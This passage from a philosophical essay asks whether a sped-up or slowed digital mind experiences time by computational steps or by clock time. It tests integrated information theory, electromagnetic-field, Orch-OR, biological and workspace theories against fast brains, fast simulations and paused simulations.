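For a mind running at ten times normal speed, one second of the note that orchestras tune to becomes a ten-second rumble near the bottom of a piano's range. Speeding up the source by the same factor removes the difference, as the third row shows. Replacing the room with a simulated one that runs at the mind's speed also removes it. For a slowed mind, the source would have to slow down.

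Like the upload watching the coffee mug fall, the second mind in the table receives different inputs, so its longer tone doesn't help us decide between the step view and the clock view. We need to compare the first and third minds, which go through the same states. Their experiences of the tone last equally long on the step view, but on the clock view the third mind's lasts a tenth as long as the first's, even though the tone sounds the same to both.

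A mind that acts on the world also has to respond in time. People recover from a stumble by moving a leg within a fraction of a second. If a mind ran at a tenth of normal speed, a response that usually takes a fifth of a second would take two seconds, and an ordinary body would be on the floor by then. The same mind would keep its balance if it had a simulated body that fell at a tenth of normal speed.

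### Is a slow mind less of a mind?

In his 1987 chapter "Fast Thinking", Dennett argued that speed is essential to intelligence. However complex a creature's thinking is, it isn't intelligent in practice if it can't pick out the important changes in its surroundings in time to deal with them. He was replying to Searle, who had argued that running the right program isn't enough to produce a mind.

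Dennett's point is convincing for intelligence, but the speed that matters is speed relative to the surroundings. A chess player who needs a day for each move would lose on time in a tournament but could do well at correspondence chess. The novel reader copes with its simulated room as well on the slow machine as on the fast one. It would be helpless in ordinary traffic at 1/32 of normal speed, but its reasoning would be no worse.

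It is harder to argue that experience requires this kind of speed. A functionalist might define pain partly by what it does, such as making you pull your hand off a stove before it burns. On that definition, a mind too slow to react in time would perhaps not be in pain. But people who are paralysed can feel pain without being able to move away from its cause, and dreamers have experiences while responding to very little around them. So experience doesn't seem to depend on responding to the world in time, even if brains evolved to do so.

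### Which comparisons matter

How long a tone sounds, whether two clicks count as a double click, whether a neuron fires and whether a body stays upright all depend on ratios between processes. Saying that the slow reader's run took 32 hours, which may seem like an absolute duration, also compares one process with another, because physicists define the second as 9,192,631,770 cycles of a particular kind of radiation from caesium atoms.

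In the other examples, the two processes interact, or both affect a third. The television beam matters to Pac-Man because the program has to keep up with it, and A's timing matters to C because C also receives B's signal. In a closed simulation, by contrast, nothing the reader thinks or feels depends on how its program's timing compares with a caesium clock. A defender of the step view might conclude that timing relative to the clock can't affect how long the reader's experience lasts.

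But the size of something can depend on a comparison with an object that never affects it. A river is 300 kilometres long whether or not anyone has put a measuring rod beside it. If an experience has an amount the way a river has a length, a clock could measure that amount without affecting the experience. The timing examples therefore don't settle whether the equal-amount premise is true. They suggest that slowing a computation would change what the experience is like only if some other process the experience depends on were not slowed too.

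## Theories that tie experience to physical processes

Changing a program's speed could matter if experience depended on a physical process that the program doesn't control. Scientists and philosophers have proposed several candidates, including the brain's causal structure, its electromagnetic field, its quantum states and its metabolism. We can test each proposal on three cases: a brain in which every process speeds up together, a computer simulation of the brain that runs at high speed, and a simulation that alternates with other programs or stops for a while.

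The answers mostly concern whether the novel reader experiences anything. If it doesn't, it has no experience that could last an hour, 3.6 seconds or 32 hours, so the step view and the clock view do not conflict in its case. A theory supports the clock view of the reader's hour only if it allows the reader to have an experience and makes the length of that experience depend on clock time.

### The time scale with the most causal power

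Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out the current version, which appeared in a journal in 2023. They begin with five features that they think every experience has. It exists for its subject, it is specific, it forms a unity, it has definite borders and it has a structure. They then look for physical systems whose power to affect themselves has the same features:

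1. Describe the system as a set of units, such as neurons or logic gates, and find the probability of each possible next state from each current state.
2. For each set of units, calculate φs, which measures how much the set's power over its own past and future states would suffer if we cut the set at its weakest point.
3. Find the set with the highest φs. This is a "complex", and no overlapping set counts as conscious.
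4. Work out the causes and effects of every group of units within the complex, and how they overlap. The resulting structure is the experience.

IIT's rule is to try every size of unit and every interval between states, and to keep the combination with the highest φs. The units therefore needn't be single neurons, and the interval needn't be as short as possible. Suppose two neurons take about 30 milliseconds to affect each other reliably. Over one millisecond, neither makes much difference to the other, and over ten seconds, noise erases any difference they made, so φs peaks somewhere in between.

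The size of the units works in a similar way. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (2016) describes a system of 55 elements in five groups of 11. The single elements have causes and effects, but no combination of them has any of its own. If we treat each group as one unit, the five units can form 31 combinations (counting each unit alone), and 30 of these have causes and effects of their own. The coarser description doesn't always score higher, however. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025), the grain at which a pair of imperfect logic gates scores higher depends on how reliably the gates work.

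In *Why does time feel the way it does?*, Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) assume that φs peaks at an interval of about 30 milliseconds for human neurons. They expect this interval to depend on how long synapses and cells take to have their effects. They don't discuss a brain that runs faster than normal, but their account implies that if every process ran 1,000 times as fast, the probabilities over 30 microseconds would be what they used to be over 30 milliseconds. φs would then peak at 30 microseconds, and the causal structure would be the same. Physical time therefore matters in IIT, but the theory doesn't require any particular number of milliseconds.

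### Why time seems to flow

Comolatti and colleagues also try to explain why a melody seems to flow. They suggest that part of the brain contains rows of units in which each unit mainly influences its neighbour on one side. In their seven-unit model, signals from the ear pass along a separate delay line, which places the newest sound at one end of the row and the oldest at the other. Each unit covers 30 milliseconds, so the row holds a trace of the last 210 milliseconds.

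Many groups of neighbouring units in the row have a cause that lies towards the newest sound and an effect that lies towards the oldest. Comolatti and colleagues identify these groups with the moments we experience, and the lopsided causes and effects with the feeling that each moment is slipping into the past. The moments overlap in a fixed order, which is why we hear C before D. They write that "time is a structure, not a process". All of this structure is present in a single 30-millisecond state, so the experience of flow doesn't have to unfold over 210 milliseconds.

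The felt duration of a moment, on this account, is the number of shortest moments, or instants, that it contains. A present with seven instants would therefore feel equally long to a brain running at normal speed and to one running 1,000 times as fast. This agrees with the step view about how long a brief experience feels, but it leaves open how much experience there is in an hour. IIT equates the quantity of consciousness with Φ, a total calculated from the causal structure of the complex in its current state. To get an amount for a whole hour, we need a rule for adding up states:

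- If we add Φ once per update, an hour of brain activity contains 120,000 updates at either speed, and the totals are equal.
- If we multiply Φ by clock time, the fast brain's total is a thousandth of the normal one.
- Comolatti and colleagues say that, in principle, a new structure exists at every tick of clock time, perhaps every picosecond, although neighbouring structures are nearly identical. If those ticks don't speed up with the brain, counting structures also gives the fast brain a thousandth of the normal total.

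IIT's definition of an experience doesn't favour any of the three rules over the others. Lee, who thinks that only brief experiences have a felt length, could accept the account of the present and reject all three rules.

### A computer made of 117 units

A digital simulation is a very different case. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares a small system with a computer that simulates it perfectly, and *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result. The original system has four units, which form a single complex. The computer has 117 units, including registers for the simulated state, a stored program and a clock, and takes eight updates to compute one step of the original. The computer as a whole has a φs of zero and breaks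 up into 24 small complexes with very simple structures.

Marshall and colleagues report that coarser descriptions of the computer, such as treating every eight updates as one, also fail to recover the original system, because the computer's natural units don't match the simulated ones and its signals pass through bottlenecks. When they simulated a different four-unit system, its causal structure differed greatly from the first system's, but the computer's stayed much the same.

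In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend the space around the computer running it. They suspect that a computer simulating a brain would also break up into many small complexes, each existing at the very short time scale of the computer's clock. Speeding up the novel reader's machine would shorten that time scale, but it wouldn't speed up the reader's experience, because none of these complexes is the reader. Sharing the processor with nine other minds wouldn't change the reader's experience either.

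IIT therefore conflicts with premise 3 of the invariance argument, even for machines that run at the same speed. Albantakis and colleagues describe three networks of three units each that count to eight. Given the same inputs, the networks go through matching overall states in the same order and produce the same output, but their units are connected differently. In the state analysed, two of the networks are single complexes with different structures, and the third splits in two. According to IIT, their experiences differ even though the same description of the program fits all three.

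### Identical behaviour and the missing structure

In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues published a well-known functionalist reply, the "unfolding argument". For any network with feedback loops, there is one without loops that behaves in exactly the same way over a limited time. Under IIT, the second network has a φs of zero. But experimenters learn what people experience from their reports and other behaviour, which would be the same for both networks, so it is hard to see what experiment could show that the loops matter.

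Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, illustrate the argument with a machine that has two variables, x and y. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y takes the old value of x, flipped if the input is 1:

x(k + 1) = y(k), and y(k + 1) = x(k) ⊕ u(k),

where u is the input and ⊕ means "one or the other but not both". One version of the machine stores x and y in two registers and reuses them at every step. The unfolded version has new components for each step and never reuses any. From outside, they behave identically. Inside, the first has a single register that plays the role of y throughout, and holding it at 1 changes everything that follows. To get the same effect in the unfolded version, an engineer would have to fix a separate component for every step.

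Kanai and Ma are functionalists, but they conclude that behaviour is not enough and that a machine's internal organisation matters. They reply to critics of simulated minds that calling something a simulation proves nothing, and that anyone who denies it experience must say which structure it lacks. Defenders of IIT can point to the computer's bottlenecks and its low φs. The dispute is then whether that structure matters to consciousness or only to electronics.

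Chalmers has also asked why IIT doesn't count the simulated network itself, since a computer can implement the kind of system to which IIT assigns a high φs. Campero and colleagues answer on IIT's behalf that the simulated units affect each other only through the processor. The verdict on real computers is still open to some doubt, because it extrapolates from an example of 117 units, as calculating φs exactly is impractical for large systems. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel describes IIT as potentially more liberal than its rivals, because it allows some current AI systems a little consciousness. This is compatible with the verdict on the novel reader if the small complexes in a chip have tiny experiences.

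### A field that belongs to the hardware

Johnjoe McFadden, a geneticist, holds that the physical basis of consciousness is the brain's electromagnetic field. According to Campero and colleagues, this view appeals partly because a field is a single thing, which could explain how colour, shape and place come together in one experience. Some evidence also suggests that fields matter to brain function. Earl Miller's laboratory found that the neurons that maintain a particular memory vary from trial to trial, and Miller has argued that the memory's stability lies in the electric field.

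If a whole brain ran 1,000 times as fast, its electric field could go through nearly the same patterns in a thousandth of the time, because changes in the field travel at the speed of light. But the magnetic field would be about 1,000 times as strong, because its strength depends on how quickly charges move. A field theorist would have to decide whether that changes the experience.

In a digital simulation, a neuron's voltage is a number stored at some address in memory. The voltages of two neighbouring neurons may be stored at opposite ends of the chip, and moving one to another address changes the chip's electromagnetic field but not the simulated brain. So the chip's field doesn't copy the brain's, however fast the simulation runs. McFadden has predicted that AI on conventional computers will never be conscious.

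A functionalist can answer that a sufficiently detailed program could also calculate the brain's field and its effects on neurons. The simulated person would then behave exactly like the original, including when talking about the unity of experience. The field theorist has to say that the real field contributes to experience in some way beyond its effects on neurons. The field theorist also has to explain what separates one subject from another, since the field extends beyond the skull and the fields of two people sitting together overlap. Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy propose that the field's topology, meaning how its regions connect, could provide this separation.

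### Conscious moments at a rate set by gravity

Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have proposed the clearest example of a theory with an absolute rate. In quantum mechanics, an object can be in a superposition, a combination of two or more states. Penrose thinks that a superposition of different arrangements of mass is unstable and collapses into one of them after roughly

τ ≈ ħ / E,

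where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the arrangements. More mass in superposition means a larger E and a quicker collapse. On the theory of "orchestrated objective reduction", such superpositions occur in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons, and each orchestrated collapse is a moment of experience.

Penrose and Hameroff have linked these moments to brain rhythms of about 40 cycles a second, which gives a τ of 25 milliseconds and an E of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. For a brain to have conscious moments 1,000 times as often, E would have to be 1,000 times as large, which would require far more protein in each superposition. If its neurons ran 1,000 times as fast but E stayed the same, an hour's worth of brain activity would take 3.6 seconds and contain 144 conscious moments instead of the usual 144,000.

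Penrose and Hameroff's theory ties experience to clock time in a way the other theories don't. But it doesn't provide a case in which two runs go through the same states with different amounts of experience. Penrose and Hameroff think that the collapses influence how neurons fire, so a brain with a thousandth as many collapses per thought would probably behave differently. The theory also gives no reason to think that the simulated reader has experiences, because a program can calculate when a collapse would occur without causing one. Penrose even argues that no program could reproduce human thought, because mathematicians can see the truth of statements that a given formal system can't prove.

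The main scientific objection is that warm, wet tissue destroys superpositions too quickly. In 2000, Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Hameroff and others revised this to as much as 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still hundreds of times shorter than 25 milliseconds. They suggest that structures in the cell might protect the superposition for longer.

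### Life in continuous time

Several scientists and philosophers connect consciousness with being alive. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that a brain's first task is to keep the body within limits it can survive, and that this need extends to every level of its biology. If so, there may be no level at which we can separate the mind from its material the way we separate a program from a computer. In work published in 2025 and 2026, he adds that an algorithm specifies only the order of its steps, while a living thing exists in continuous physical time and has to keep resisting decay. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on present trends, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

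Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, emphasises metabolism and the brain's large-scale electrical rhythms, which involve much more than signals passing between neurons. Jaan Aru, one of Campero's co-authors, takes a position closer to functionalism. With Borjan Milinkovic, he defends "biological computationalism", the view that brains compute in an unusual way. Their computation mixes discrete events with continuous change, has no clean division between levels, and depends throughout on a limited energy supply.

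None of these views includes a fixed number of conscious moments per second, but they make the first of our three cases harder to imagine. Warming a brain speeds it up slightly, but some processes respond to temperature much more than others, so their relative speeds change. Over a narrow range, cooling can slow a process without distorting it much. In 2008, Michael Long and Michale Fee cooled a small region in the brains of zebra finches and slowed the birds' song by up to 45 per cent, with little effect on the sounds. Speeding up a whole animal by a factor of 1,000 would require replacing its chemistry.

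The philosopher Rosa Cao uses a similar point against Chalmers's silicon neurons. A real neuron responds to many chemicals, and its response depends on where they reach it and on its history. It also keeps rebuilding its connections. Cao doubts that anything made of very different material could do all of this. If she is right, the series of brains in the fading qualia argument can't be built, and neither can a hybrid that runs faster than its owner. A functionalist will reply that some of this detail may not matter to experience, and that a simulation could include whatever does.

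On the stronger biological views, a simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive, so the reader has no experience at any speed. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) makes a related argument from thermodynamics, that causal power needs a physical basis that sustains it against decay. But continuous activity can't be essential to life, since dried tardigrades can revive after years and frozen human embryos have developed normally after decades. Ordinary computer memory also decays, so the machine has to restore its contents many times a second. A defender of the biological view can reply that the computer doesn't do this to preserve itself, but then the view depends on the activity's purpose rather than its continuity.

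### Milliseconds in workspaces and feedback loops

Scientists have timed the processes that other theories of consciousness describe, but those theories don't obviously depend on the measured durations. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues have found that the broadcasts described by global workspace theory tend to happen about 300 milliseconds after an image appears. According to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, signals sweep forwards through the visual system in about 100 milliseconds, and an experience occurs only when later areas send signals back to earlier ones.

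A study of babies suggests that these numbers are facts about human neurons rather than part of the theories. In 2013, Sid Kouider, Dehaene and colleagues showed infants faces for different lengths of time. They found a late brain response like the one that accompanies conscious sight in adults, but in five-month-olds it began only after about 900 milliseconds. The researchers took this as a sign that the same process runs more slowly in babies, not as evidence that babies fail to meet a 300-millisecond requirement.

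As in Izhikevich's model of neurons, the proportions between durations do seem to matter. Suppose activity in an early visual area fades with a time constant of 100 milliseconds and feedback arrives after 50 milliseconds. About 61 per cent of the activity is left for the feedback to act on. If both processes run 1,000 times as fast, the same percentage is left. If only the feedback is slower, arriving after 500 milliseconds, less than 1 per cent is left and the loop fails. A simulation preserves these proportions at any speed.

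The theories can therefore support the step view's claim that fast and slow readers have experiences of the same character, provided we read them as describing an organisation that a computer could have. Some people read them more physically. *Life as Plasmas* treats a workspace as incomplete unless something physically sustains the information in it, and someone could similarly require feedback to pass between real neurons. On those readings, a digital reader has no experience, so its speed is again irrelevant.

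### The three cases compared

| What experience depends on | A whole brain, 1,000 times as fast | A fast digital simulation | A simulation that is shared or paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal structure (IIT) | Same structures, with instants of 30 microseconds | No experience for the simulated brain | No experience for the simulated brain |
| Electromagnetic field | Similar electric patterns, but a stronger magnetic field | No experience like the brain's | No experience like the brain's |
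| Gravitational collapse | Fewer conscious moments per thought, unless E also rises | No experience | No experience |
| Metabolism | No stated limit, but probably impossible with the same chemistry | No experience on the stronger views | No experience on the stronger views |
| A workspace or feedback, read as organisation | Same character | Same character | Same character, with the gap undecided |

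Of the theories in the table, only gravitational collapse ties the rate of experience to clock time, and it does so for brains, not simulations. Under the others, experience either keeps its character when everything speeds up or never occurs in the computer. So someone who finds IIT or a biological view convincing has a reason to reject premise 3, but no reason yet to accept the clock view. To apply the clock view to the reader's hour, they would have to hold that a digital mind is conscious and that its experience accumulates with physical time. The second claim is about how much experience there is, while the theories in the table mostly concern whether experience occurs and what it is like.

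The table's last column would be different if we paused a real brain instead of a simulation. IIT's defenders hold that silent neurons can contribute to consciousness as long as they could still fire, but neurons held completely still could not fire. Each one's next state would depend only on its own present state, so cutting the brain in half would change nothing, and φs would be zero. But for a chip with the right structure and a regular clock, φs might peak at an interval that includes the still period between ticks. One state of the complex would then cover both the change and the wait, so under IIT, experience would belong neither to transitions alone nor to states alone. A field theorist would find the frozen brain harder to classify, because it could in principle keep a steady electric field for as long as the charges stayed in place.

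### Could fast artificial neurons settle it?

Accelerated analogue hardware is an interesting test because it avoids one of the objections to ordinary computers under IIT, since the circuits of BrainScaleS-2 affect one another without a central processor in between. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that, under IIT, a silicon brain would be conscious if its causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. Marshall and colleagues propose using BrainScaleS hardware to imitate a small system and then comparing the two causal structures. They expect one of three results: the hardware has little structure of its own, it has a rich structure unrelated to that of the system it imitates, or the two structures match.

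A match would give defenders of IIT grounds for thinking that a large enough version of the chip could be conscious. Penrose and Hameroff would point out that the chip has no microtubules, and supporters of the stronger biological views would point out that it isn't alive. Field theorists would want to compare the fields, which would probably differ because a chip is flat and its wiring is laid out differently. The experiment wouldn't show which theory was right, because it would measure only causal structure and the chip's reports would be the same whichever theory was true.

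It also wouldn't show how long the chip's experience lasted. Suppose engineers built a second chip with the same connections but slower circuits, and both chips had the causal structure of a brain. According to IIT, they would have the same experiences in the same order, but each instant would last 30 microseconds on the fast chip and 30 milliseconds on the slow one. A defender of the clock view could still say that the slow chip had 1,000 times as much experience, and a defender of the step view could still deny it. Matching the chips would also take careful engineering, because noise in a circuit doesn't automatically speed up with its signals, and a change in the balance between them could alter both the causal structure and the interval at which φs is highest.
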